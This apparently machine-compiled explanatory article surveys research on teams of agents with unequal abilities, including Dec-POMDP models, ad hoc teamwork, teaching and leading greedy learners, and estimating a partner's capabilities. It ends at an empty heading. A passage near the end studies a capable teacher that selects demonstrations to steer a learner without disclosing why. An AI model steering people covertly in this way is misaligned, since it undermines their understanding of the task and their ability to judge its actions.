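# Teamwork between agents with very unequal abilities and different available actions

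## What makes a team asymmetric, and how is it modelled?

An asymmetric team is a group of agents that work towards the same goal but differ greatly in what they perceive, how fast they act, how well they choose or what they can do. An agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Examples include a surgeon working with a robotic arm and a novice playing a cooperative video game with an expert program. Research on these teams draws on robotics, experiments with human players and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

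Much of the theory starts from partners who are alike. For example, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) develop the training method in *ConventionPlay* for two-player tasks in which both players have the same actions and kinds of observation. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) find that most tasks in the wider literature either give both partners the same actions or let them take turns, with time to decide before each move.

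### Four kinds of difference

Teammates can differ in what they perceive. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests agents in a simulated kitchen where only one of two cooks sees the recipe. The other has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

In the spacecraft simulator that Simmons and colleagues use, a program can react faster than a person. The simulator advances one frame every 20 milliseconds, and an ordinary program can respond to each frame. Based on studies of human reaction, the researchers allow a person 140 to 190 milliseconds, or seven to nine frames, to respond to an event with a key press.

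The partners in the same simulator also have different available actions. One switches the main engine on or off, and the other fires the left thruster, the right thruster or neither. Neither partner can land the craft alone. This is partitioned control, in which each partner alone commands certain actions. Under shared control, both partners control the same movements.

Competence means choosing well among the actions one has. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game tree. An AI player takes a branch that leads to a joint reward of 8 if the human then picks the best option. The human is free to pick it but picks the other, and both get 1, the worst result in the game. In the competitive version, a human mistake helps the AI player, raising its result from 3 to 7.

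Competence and action space, the set of actions an agent can take, are easily confused because a deficit in either lowers the score. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the weaker partner perfect advice. If it could then do as well as anyone, the gap was one of competence. If not, something was missing from its action space. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a problem with both gaps. Two agents take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed slot machine. The "teacher" knows what each arm pays on average and may pull any of them. The "learner" does not know the payoffs and can pull only the two arms with the lower averages. Information can help the learner choose the better of its two arms, but it still cannot pull the best arm on the machine. A team can therefore use advice and training to narrow a gap in competence, but needs a division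 of labour to deal with a gap in action space.

### The standard model

Researchers usually model a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate the model with the example of two robots pushing a box. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each must often act on its own sensor readings alone.

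Time in the model runs in steps. At every step the world is in some state, which no agent need see in full. Each agent receives its own observation and picks an action from its own set. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the whole team receives a single reward. In symbols, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨n, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩, where

- n is the number of agents and S the set of states;
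- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i;
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) turns state s into state s′;
- R(s, a) is the one reward that all agents share;
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ).

Agent i's policy πᵢ maps its history of observations and actions to probabilities over Aᵢ. The team aims to find the policies that maximise the expected total reward, J(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

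Finding them is very hard. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even when the task lasts fewer steps than there are states. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably need doubly exponential time. For a single agent that sees the full state, polynomial time is enough. In their proof, two agents each see a different square of a large grid and must name a tile for it. They are certain to avoid a penalty only if both answer from the same complete, consistent tiling of the grid. Both choose from the same list of tiles, but the task is hard because neither knows which square the other has seen.

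Differences in perception enter the model through Ωᵢ and O. Differences in available actions enter through Aᵢ, but also through P, since two agents may get different results from the same command. For example, a robot can have a pick-up command and still fail to lift an object. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies different kinds of robots that tidy a home together. It keeps a separate list of capabilities for each robot: its height, its manipulation ability, the heaviest object it can lift and the number of steps its battery allows.

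An agent's competence is how close its policy πᵢ comes to the best one available to it, and the tuple has no entry for this. In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) make the separation between structure and competence precise. They define two agents as the same structural type if the agents can be exchanged, with a suitable relabelling of states, actions and observations, so that the value of every possible set of policies carries over unchanged. They show that agents can differ in type even when they share one reward. The classification does not depend on which policies the agents follow, so an expert and a beginner in interchangeable roles count as the same type.

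In the standard model, agents cannot differ in speed, because each acts once per step and the state does not change until all of them have chosen. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) sort the differences between agents into five formal kinds: observation, response to the environment, effect on the environment, objective and policy. They leave unequal lengths of decision step and unequal computing resources to an appendix on unconventional cases.

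### Adding time to think

One remedy is to have the environment advance at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing, as in *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026). At each frame, the environment applies the action the agent has submitted by then, or a default (usually doing nothing) if there is none. The agent has a fast reflex policy, a slow planner, and a small network that decides how many frames, k, to spend on planning. The reflex policy controls the agent for k − 1 frames, and the planned action takes effect on frame k. More planning yields better actions, but the environment changes while the agent plans. Speed and competence are therefore partly interchangeable in real time.

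Simmons and colleagues add time to the model differently, by placing delays between a simulated partner and the game. The partner receives old observations from a buffer, its key presses arrive late, and after each press it must pause for another 120 to 150 milliseconds on average. This keeps the step-by-step form of the Dec-POMDP but makes the state larger, because it has to include the observations and actions still in transit.

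The machine can be the slower partner. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that language models are conventionally trained to reason in an environment that stays static while they write out their reasoning. That suits programming, where little changes in the meantime, but in a changing environment a model that reasons at length may act too late. Experimenters can also remove the difference in speed. In the game that people played for *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the environment advanced only after every human and AI agent had submitted an action. Results from such a game are informative about coordination, but they don't show how people would fare with a partner that acts many times before they can react.

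### Teammates who have never met

A designer who controls all the agents can choose their policies together, but a person who sits down with an unfamiliar program cannot. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates and without any prior agreement. Stone and colleagues open their 2010 paper on the problem with strangers who run to help an injured cyclist in a foreign park. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training, and some of them share no language. They challenge researchers to build a single agent that can cooperate well with many sorts of teammate, including ones that sense more or less than it does and ones that are more or less mobile.

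One proposed method scores candidate teammates by substitution. An evaluator draws a team that can reach a minimum score from a pool of agents, replaces a random member with the candidate and records the result. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. Every agent in the pool must belong to at least one team that can reach the minimum. This condition is weak, because an agent that contributes nothing would meet it if its teammates could reach the minimum without it.

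*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates' policies, and a common objective. Teammates may learn during the task, but the agent cannot change how they learn. It can only act on what it knows about them, including what it can find out about their abilities while working with them.

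If an agent knew its partner's policy π₂, it could compute a best response, the policy π₁ that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Agents usually don't know this policy, so designers need stand-ins for the partner during training. In self-play, the stand-in is a copy of the agent. When the two roles differ, designers can still use self-play by assigning roles at random and letting the policy depend on the role, as Sriraman and colleagues note. This handles unequal actions and observations, but it doesn't provide a weaker or slower partner, because the copy is as skilled and quick as the original.

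Copies also develop habits that strangers lack. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score 1 every time, whereas strangers who guess score 0.1 on average. The choice of lever is a convention, meaning one of several ways to do a joint task that works only if both partners follow it. Researchers detect such habits through cross-play, in which they pair agents that did not train together. Hu and colleagues recommend cross-play as a cheap substitute for tests with people. It is uncertain how good a substitute it is, and Simmons and colleagues have designed an experiment with human players to check.

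### Two test games

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game, for research on coordination. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Both cooks have the same six commands, which are to move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, but the floor plan affects what each cook can achieve with them. In the layout called Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is closer to the onions and the other to the serving area, so the team gains if each specialises. In Forced Coordination, neither can deliver a soup alone. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this layout as having the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving point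 on the other, so that everything must pass over a counter. The successor, *OvercookedV2* (2025), limits how far each cook can see and gives some information to only one of them.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in every colour, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero, although many researchers count the points scored up to then. There are too few tokens to identify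 every card, so good players also rely on conventions about what the choice of hint means. One type of agent that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 23.97 points with the partner it had trained with and 2.52 with partners from separate runs of the same method. The players see different cards, but no seat is much better than another, so Hanabi tests differences in perception without a gap in ability.

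### Measuring the team, and the goal it shares

Reports of "successful" human-AI teams often conflate augmentation with complementarity. Augmentation means that the human does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity, which *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls synergy, means that the team does better than its best member alone. Suppose that a person alone scores 60, an AI system alone 90 and the two together 85. There is augmentation, because the person gains 25 points, but no complementarity, because the team scores 5 points below the AI system alone. Anyone who cared only about the score would leave the person out. This pattern is common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pool experiments with generative AI and find that, on average, there is augmentation but the team does worse than the better of the two alone.

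Complementarity is a demanding standard only when each partner could do the task alone. When the spacecraft's controls are split between two players, neither can land it alone, so any successful landing beats both solo results. The comparison is informative again if the experimenter also measures how well each player does with all the controls.

Both yardsticks require agreement on what counts as a good result. In the Dec-POMDP, agreement is complete because all agents share a single R, and Stone and colleagues likewise describe the strangers' goals in their setting as "perfectly aligned". Mirsky and colleagues, however, let teammates have individual aims as long as these do not conflict with the common task. Assuming a fully shared goal is useful for studying how unequal ability affects a team when no agent has a reason to deceive or hold back. But it leaves out whether a person would accept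 a lower score to keep control or continue learning, and how people could tell whether a far more capable AI system shares their goal. Posing these questions formally requires a model with a separate reward for each agent, which Hu and colleagues treat as the general case.

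## What should the better-informed partner do when it cannot change the other?

Two partners can share a goal completely and still know very different amounts about how to reach it. Normally the better-informed one would explain what it knows. *To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) studies a case in which it can't explain and nobody can improve the other partner.

In one example, a robot built in 2009 collects aluminium cans from two beaches, making about one trip a day. Each month it tries both beaches once, then goes to whichever has the higher average yield. By 2015 nobody can reprogram it. Aluminium has become more valuable, so the owners add a second robot that works while the first one recharges. The new robot can reach a third, busier beach and check a website that predicts how busy each beach will be. The robots cannot communicate, but each observes where the other went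 and how many cans it collected. Working alone, the new robot would always go to the busiest beach, but the team may collect more if it visits one of the old robot's beaches, because the old robot will add the result to its averages and may choose better next time.

Stone and Kraus model this as the three-armed slot machine described above, with a best, a middle and a worst arm. The informed teacher can pull any arm, but the learner can pull only the middle and worst arms. The teacher also knows how many rounds are left. The learner is greedy, meaning it first tries any of its arms that it has never seen pulled, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. Both see all results, and the teacher aims to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

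### What a lesson costs and what it buys

The teacher should never pull the worst arm. In the last round, if the teacher pulls the worst arm, the team can expect at most the worst arm's average plus the middle arm's. If it pulls the best arm, the team can expect at least the best arm's average plus the worst arm's, which is more. The rule also holds with many rounds left, even though a bad result from the worst arm could put the learner off it. The proof compares a plan that includes such a pull with an alternative in which the teacher pulls the best arm and watches the learner's own results. If the teacher can eventually tell from these results how the original plan would have gone, it can copy the rest of that plan, having gained extra pulls of the best arm. If it never can, the alternative still contains more pulls of the best arm and fewer of the worst.

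Demonstrating an arm is also wasteful if the learner is about to try it anyway. A learner that already favours the middle arm will pull it on its next turn and reveal the same information, while the teacher can collect the best arm's payoff. For the same reason, the teacher should not teach at the start of a task, when the learner will try its arms unprompted.

Teaching can therefore help only when past luck has made the worst arm look better than the middle one. Suppose the three arms give average rewards of 10, 9 and 5, but the learner has seen one reward of 6 from the middle arm and one of 7 from the worst. One round is left. If the teacher pulls the best arm, the learner pulls the worst, and the team's expected total is 15. If the teacher pulls the middle arm instead, a reward above 8 would raise that arm's observed average above 7, and the learner would switch to it. When the chance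 of such a reward is more than one half, the team's expected total is more than 16.

The trade-off is clearest when each arm pays either 1 or 0. Let p∗, p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the best, middle and worst arms pay 1. Suppose that the learner has seen the middle arm succeed in 0 of 1 pulls and the worst arm in 1 of 3. One success would raise the middle arm's record to 1 of 2 and change the learner's choice, while a failure would leave the choice as it was. With one round left, the team expects

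- p∗ + p₂ if the teacher pulls the best arm;
- p₁ + p₁² + (1 − p₁)p₂ if it pulls the middle arm.

Teaching is better if p∗ − p₁ < p₁(p₁ − p₂). The left side is the reward the teacher gives up, and the right side is the chance that the lesson works times the learner's gain if it does. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, the expected total reward with teaching is 0.8. Without teaching, it is 0.7 at p∗ = 0.6 and 0.9 at p∗ = 0.8, so the break-even point is p∗ = 0.7. If the worst arm's record were so good that no single success could change the learner's choice, teaching would be worse at any value of p∗.

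Teaching is harder to justify when the teacher's best action is much better than any the learner can take. The teacher gives up p∗ − p₁ with each lesson, and all the lessons together can improve each of the learner's remaining turns by at most p₁ − p₂ on average. With r rounds left, teaching cannot be worthwhile if p∗ − p₁ exceeds r(p₁ − p₂). When p∗ − p₁ is large, the teacher therefore needs many rounds to make up for even one lesson.

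More rounds do not always favour teaching, though. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with p∗ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.16, in which the learner has seen 1 success in 3 pulls of the middle arm and 2 in 5 of the worst. The teacher should teach with two rounds left, or with five or more (checked up to 16), but not with one, three or four. This is because the learner can also correct itself. In a more extreme example, the two averages are so close that a single failure of the worst arm would make the learner switch. With one round left, the teacher should teach, since doing so gives up little reward. With two, it should leave the learner alone, because the learner's own next pull will very probably fail and teach it the same thing without the teacher giving up any reward.

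For arms with a fixed set of possible payoffs, the teacher can calculate its best choice by dynamic programming, which solves the last round first and works backwards. For every possible record of successes and failures, the algorithm compares the expected total with and without teaching. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of rounds. In one example with 15 rounds, the teacher should pull the best arm in 80,300 of the 81,600 situations covered. This suggests that lessons should be rare, although the count gives unlikely situations the same weight as likely ones. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, there is a formula only for the last round. Stone and Kraus tried three rules of thumb for longer games, including "never teach", and none did best consistently.

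If the learner has more than two arms, the teacher may also want to protect it from a disastrous one. Stone and colleagues describe a learner with three arms, where the first pays 10 or −9, the second 1 or −1, and the third 0 or −1,000,000, each with equal probability. The learner has seen the third arm only once, when it paid 0. It prefers the first arm, but after one bad result there it would turn to the third. With two rounds left, the teacher should pull the second arm, which is neither the learner's best option nor its next choice. If this raises the second arm's average enough, the learner will turn to that arm instead of the third after a bad result on the first.

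### Leading a teammate step by step

In the slot machine game, each pull has its own payoff, but in many tasks the payoff depends on what both partners do at the same moment. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) had already studied this case in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, using the example of an old trading program that a firm relies on and can't easily modify. The 2013 article uses the example of two Mars rovers. The newer rover knows which areas are best to explore. The older one, the follower, sees only its partner's last move and makes the best reply to it, as if the partner were going to repeat it.

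The article illustrates the problem with this payoff matrix. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and the number in that cell is what the team earns that round.

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **a₁** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The partners start at (a₀, b₀) and earn 25. They could earn 40 at (a₂, b₂), but the follower will not move to b₂ until it has seen a₂. If the leader jumps straight to a₂, the team earns 25, then 0, then 40 in every later round, so its total shortfall from 40 is 15 + 40 = 55. If the leader goes through a₁ instead, the team earns 10 in the second round because the follower is still at b₀. In the third round, the follower responds to a₁ with b₁ while the leader moves on to a₂, and the team earns 33. It earns 40 in every round after that. This route takes one round longer, but the total shortfall is only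 15 + 30 + 7 = 52.

To find the route with the smallest total shortfall, the leader again works backwards. Once it has played a₂, the follower will play b₂ next, so the only shortfall left is the current round's, which is 7 at (a₂, b₁) and 40 at (a₂, b₀). At (a₁, b₀) the shortfall is 30 and the follower is about to play b₁. The leader's best next move is a₂, which adds 7 for a total of 37. At the start the follower is about to repeat b₀, so the leader compares 37 for a₁ with 40 for a₂ and chooses a₁. Adding the opening round's 15 gives 52. The calculation is fast because the follower's next move depends only on the leader's last one, and the best route never repeats a leader's move, since the leader could skip everything in between. The running time therefore grows only with the cube of the number of available moves.

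Gradual leading can be the best strategy in other matrices too. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random matrices of each size from 3×3 to 10×10 and counted those with at least one starting point from which the leader should not jump straight to its final move. They found 44 among the 3×3 matrices and 928 among the 10×10 ones.

### Followers with longer memories, and followers that err

Suppose the follower instead replies to the mix of the leader's last three moves. The leader then has to play a₂ twice before the follower switches to b₂, so the direct route has a total shortfall of 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual route, the leader has to play a₁ twice, then a₂ three times while the follower is at b₁, for a total of 15 + 60 + 21 = 96. The direct route is now slightly better, so a small difference in how the follower learns can change the best way to lead it. (The article gives 106 for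 the gradual route because it counts the opening round's payoff, 25, instead of its shortfall, 15.)

The calculation also becomes much harder when the follower remembers more than one move. Finding the route with the smallest total loss is then NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. Within 30 seconds on a laptop, the researchers' program could handle 60 possible moves per player when the follower remembered one move, but only four when it remembered five.

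A follower may also make random mistakes. In another of the paper's matrices, the leader should aim for a combination worth 100 if the follower picks at random up to 30% of the time. If the follower does so 40% of the time, the leader should choose a different row, where the target is worth only 99 but the follower's mistakes lower the average payoff less. A strong partner should therefore sometimes give up the ideal plan for one that is less affected by mistakes.

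### Several followers, and uncertainty about who they are

A single follower will always end up at the best combination of moves if the leader plays its own move from that combination and waits. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that this can fail with two followers. In its example, a leader and two followers have two moves each, and the best combination yields 20. But each follower's best reply to the other's first move is its own first move, whatever the leader does. Once both followers play their first moves, neither will switch, and the leader can get at most 8. Adding more leaders may not help if there are at least two followers.

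The leader should then aim for the best outcome it can reach, which may be a repeating cycle of joint actions. Agmon and Stone draw a graph with a node for every joint action and an arrow for every transition the leader can bring about. An algorithm finds the reachable cycle with the lowest average loss, then the path to it with the lowest total loss. Its running time is polynomial in the number of joint actions, but each additional teammate multiplies that number.

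All of this assumes that the leader knows how its teammates behave. Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, consider a leader that doesn't know whether a teammate is a simple follower or another informed agent. With only two agents, the leader can reasonably safely assume a simple follower and adjust later, because a mistake delays the best outcome but does not rule it out. In a team of four, however, they construct a case in which the wrong assumption traps the other two members in a cycle that yields an average of 3.5 per round instead of 20, and the leader can't get them out even after it discovers its mistake.

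Their algorithm, REACT, looks for such points of no return. There it picks the action with the highest expected long-run payoff, given the probability of each type of teammate. Elsewhere it minimises the payoff lost on the way to the target. They tested it on 10 million random matrices for four agents with three moves each, with four possible types for the unknown teammate. When the leader mistook a simple follower for an informed agent, the team missed its best cycle in 27,618 cases. REACT reduced this to 9,709. The opposite mistake made the team miss its best cycle in only 88 cases, and REACT did no better. Misjudgements were most harmful when the teammate never used one of its three moves, which the researchers use to model lower ability or incomplete information. The team then missed its best cycle in 54,072 to 73,932 cases, depending on what the leader wrongly assumed, compared with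 16,829 under REACT.

In these tests, the harm depended more on the teammate's actual type than on whether the leader over- or underestimated it. Mistaking a simple follower for a weaker type caused even more misses (32,730 to 39,097) than mistaking it for an informed agent. An informed teammate can compensate for the leader's mistake better than a more limited one can. Traps occurred in well under 1% of matrices, but the researchers caution that random matrices, which usually offer many routes to any outcome, may not resemble real tasks.

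### People as leaders

Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021), in *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, put people in the leading role. Two partners choose at the same time, the payoff depends on the combination, and neither knows the odds at first. The partner with better feedback about the payoffs leads. The other counts the leader's recent moves to predict the next one, then chooses its own move to fit. For each possible move, it adds a bonus to the average payoff so far, with a larger bonus for combinations the team has rarely tried. Adding such a bonus is the standard "upper confidence bound" (UCB) method for balancing exploration against exploitation.

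In the comparison version, called Naïve UCB, each agent picks the combination it wants to try and plays its half, assuming its partner will play the other. If the agents have received different feedback, they may want different combinations, and then neither gets the one it wants. In simulations, teams of such agents kept losing payoff at a steady rate. For the partner-aware version, Bıyık and colleagues prove that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of time, so mistakes become rarer as play continues. The proof requires a leader that uses UCB and plays every move twice in a row.

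Human leaders do neither, so the researchers tested the follower with people. In one experiment, 58 participants stacked burgers with a robot, five of them with a real robot and the others online. The person decided whether the patty or the cheese went first, and the robot made a similar choice between lettuce and tomato. The robot registered only half of the satisfied customers and counted the other half as dissatisfied. Participants made 20 burgers with each version of the robot. On average, 13.5 burgers satisfied the customer with the partner-aware robot and 12.7 with the naïve one. Participants also found the partner-aware robot less insistent on inferior burgers.

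In the second, longer experiment, 24 participants each played 50 simulated casinos of 1,000 rounds. Each casino had a two-by-two grid of slot machines. The person chose the row and the program chose the column, but the program saw only 40% of the winnings. Participants won about 6% more coins with the partner-aware program, and 23 of the 24 lost less relative to the best possible play. Even so, participants tended to think they would have earned more alone.

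People can evidently lead a machine through their choices alone, if the machine takes those choices into account. But the advantage is not guaranteed for every leader. When Bıyık and colleagues simulated a leader with a decision rule that earlier research had found to resemble human choices, the losses kept growing at a steady rate no matter how long a memory they gave the follower. The experiments also don't show how people respond to being led, because the person was always the better-informed partner.

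### When the weaker partner can notice

The teaching and leading results rest on three strong assumptions: the teammate's behaviour is fixed and known, both partners want exactly the same thing, and they can't talk. Stone and colleagues defend the first by pointing to old machines, whose behaviour may be on record even if they have never worked in a team together. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a more general problem, in which the agent starts with a list of teammates whose attributes may be incomplete, so it has to model their behaviour or infer their type. Missing information matters a great deal for teaching, because the right decision can depend on details of the learner's history. In one of Stone and Kraus's examples, the teacher should teach a learner that has seen 2 successes in 6 pulls of the middle arm but not one that has seen 1 in 3. A teacher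 would rarely know a person's experience that precisely, or how much of it the person remembers.

Teaching can still be the better choice when the learner departs slightly from the model. If the learner in the 10, 9 and 5 example picks an arm at random 1% of the time, teaching is worth about 16 and not teaching about 15. People depart from the model more fundamentally, because they can think about why the teacher acted as it did.

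Teaching can be more effective when the learner knows that the teacher is well informed and wants the team to succeed. Such a teacher has no reason to pull the worst arm, so when it pulls one of the learner's two arms, she can conclude that this is the better one, even if it gives no reward. Teaching now works every time instead of with probability p₁, so in the last round it is worthwhile whenever p∗ − p₁ < p₁ − p₂. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, the break-even value of p∗ rises from 0.7 to 0.9. At p∗ = 0.8, the expected total reward is 0.9 without teaching, 0.8 with teaching if the learner is greedy, and 1.0 with teaching if she reasons about the teacher's choice.

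The teacher would do better still if it could talk, because it could pull the best arm and name the middle one, for an expected total of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Most of the dilemma in the original model comes from the ban on communication. In practice, agents can often communicate, but messages take time and attention. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers this case. Its agents learn when to advise their teammates, including teammates unlike themselves, and can do so when giving advice carries a penalty. They learned faster than agents using earlier teaching methods and learned to coordinate on tasks where those methods failed. But the adviser still has to estimate how much each piece of advice will help.

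The person's inference also depends on trust. Stone and colleagues note that trust isn't an issue in the bandit model, where the learner sees the teacher's actual results. In the matrix game, they suggest that the follower might be stuck at b₀ because it doesn't fully know the payoffs or doesn't trust the leader to play its part in the best combination. If the leader could explain the plan and the follower trusted it, both would reach (a₂, b₂) in the next round, with a total loss of 15 instead of 52.

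Without an explanation, a person may mistake leading for a malfunction. The team has been earning 25 points a round, and its more capable member suddenly makes a move that earns 10 or nothing. The person might sensibly stay at b₀ and wait for the problem to pass. While they wait, the team earns 15 points a round less than before if the leader has moved to a₁, and 25 less if it has moved to a₂. If the person never moves, the leader should return to a₀. A leader that is unsure how someone will react therefore has another reason to take the gradual route, because the team loses fewer points if the attempt fails.

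A person who notices the steering may also start to steer back. Agmon and colleagues analyse a version of this in which each of two informed agents may take the other for a simple follower. They prove that reasoning about what each assumes about the other is useful only to a limited depth. But their agents share a payoff matrix, so neither objects to the outcome the other is steering toward.

People may object even if they want the team to do well, because they may also want to understand the task or make their own decisions. In the example with the disastrous third arm, the teacher's demonstrations are honest in that the learner sees real payoffs, but the teacher selects them to keep the learner away from that arm rather than to give it an accurate picture of all three. A person who found this out might be grateful for the protection, or might give the teacher's later demonstrations less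 weight. The model cannot represent the second reaction, because its learner gives every result the same weight regardless of who produced it or why.

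## How can an agent find out what an unfamiliar teammate can do?

Most of the results on teaching and leading assume that the better-informed partner already knows how its teammate behaves. An agent with an unfamiliar teammate has to find this out. It can watch the teammate, practise beforehand with many kinds of partner, run small tests during the task, or ask.

### Choosing from a list of possible teammates

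The usual way to learn by watching is type-based inference, in which the agent compares its teammate with a list of possible ones, called types. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, define a type as a function that takes everything observed so far and returns a probability for each action the teammate might take next. The method has four steps:

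1. The designer draws up the list. Experts can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from data. Mirsky and colleagues mention a project that took its types from the work a large group of students handed in for an assignment.
2. The agent gives each type a starting probability, often the same for all.
3. When the teammate acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to this action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, P(θ | H, a) ∝ P(a | H, θ) · P(θ | H), where θ is the type, H the history so far and a the new action.
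4. The agent plans against the updated belief. Many programs simulate the rest of the task with teammates drawn from the list and pick the action with the best average result. The agent then returns to step 3.

This can work within a few actions if the list contains a type close to the real teammate. If it doesn't, the rescaling hides the problem, because the probabilities add up to 1 even if every type predicts the teammate's actions badly. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) examines how an agent could detect that its types are wrong, a question earlier AI research had largely not addressed.

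An agent can also rule out the right type by mistake. If a type's settings are slightly wrong, it may give zero probability to something the teammate then does, and no later evidence can make the agent reconsider that type. Albrecht and Stone recommend using tiny probabilities instead of zeros. They also let the agent estimate numerical settings within each type, so the designer doesn't have to list every variant. They tested this in a foraging game where agents have different skill levels and can lift an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Agents that revised the settings of just one type per step completed substantially more tasks than agents with random settings.

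For teams with unequal abilities, a more basic difficulty remains. Albrecht and Stone assume that the agent knows which actions its teammate has.

### "Cannot" or "chose not to"

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) drops this assumption. It describes a household robot whose human partner leaves it to carry a bulky object. The person may be unable to carry the object or prefer to do something else.

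Suppose the robot considers two explanations equally likely: the person can't lift the box and always leaves it, or they can lift it but still leave it 90% of the time when the robot is free to take it. After the person leaves the box once, the probability that they can't lift it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.53. After ten times, it is 0.74. If a person who could lift the box would always leave it to the robot, both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the probability stays at 0.5 however long the robot watches.

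To tell them apart, the robot needs a situation in which they predict different things. It could create one by leaving the box where it is. Suppose that an able person who sees this lifts the box 80% of the time. If the box stays put, the probability of inability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83, so one test is more informative than ten rounds of watching. If the person lifts the box, the robot knows that they can. Repeated failures would make inability more likely but never certain.

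However, testing a teammate takes time. Say that the robot takes 4 minutes to fetch the box, while waiting for the person takes 1 minute if they lift it and 10 if they don't. The chance that they lift it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so waiting takes 6.4 minutes on average. If the robot considers only the current day, it should therefore fetch the box itself, but if it does this every day, it will never learn what the person can do. Once the person has proved able, waiting takes only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 minutes on average, which saves 1.2 minutes on each later day. The test takes 2.4 minutes longer than fetching the box and has a 40% chance of making this saving possible, so it is worthwhile if more than five days remain afterwards.

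Tisnikar and colleagues instead assume that the robot knows the partner's preferences. They describe the partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. An action that requires a missing capability has no effect. After each task, the robot generates 500 random capability lists, plans the whole task for both partners under each one, and keeps the lists whose plan closely resembles what happened. It then estimates the probability of each capability as the share of the kept lists that include it.

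They first tested the method in a simulated apartment. The team loses 1 point when the person moves a plate and 4 when the robot does. So if the person leaves a plate alone, the robot has good reason to infer that they can't move it. After five tasks, the robot's estimates of the 20 capabilities were almost error-free. At first the person had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. This fell to below 30% when the person could do most things and below 5% when they could do little.

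The method did less well in a version of Overcooked, where many plans are equally good. After five tasks with simulated partners, it still misjudged 18 to 20% of the ten capabilities. The robot planned fewer impossible actions for its partner, but with two of the three kinds of partner it needed correction about as often as before. Knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict which of several workable plans they will follow.

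Fifteen people then played 15 rounds each with some of their actions blocked. Their play seldom resembled the single plan that the method computed for each capability list, and its estimates were wrong for 46–75% of the capabilities. A version that compares their play with up to 50 plans per list reduced this to 27–39%. Still, in most cases the robot could have done about as well by assuming that people can do everything. For players who couldn't handle vegetables, for example, this assumption is wrong for 30% of the capabilities, compared with 29% for the improved method.

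### Teammates who want something else

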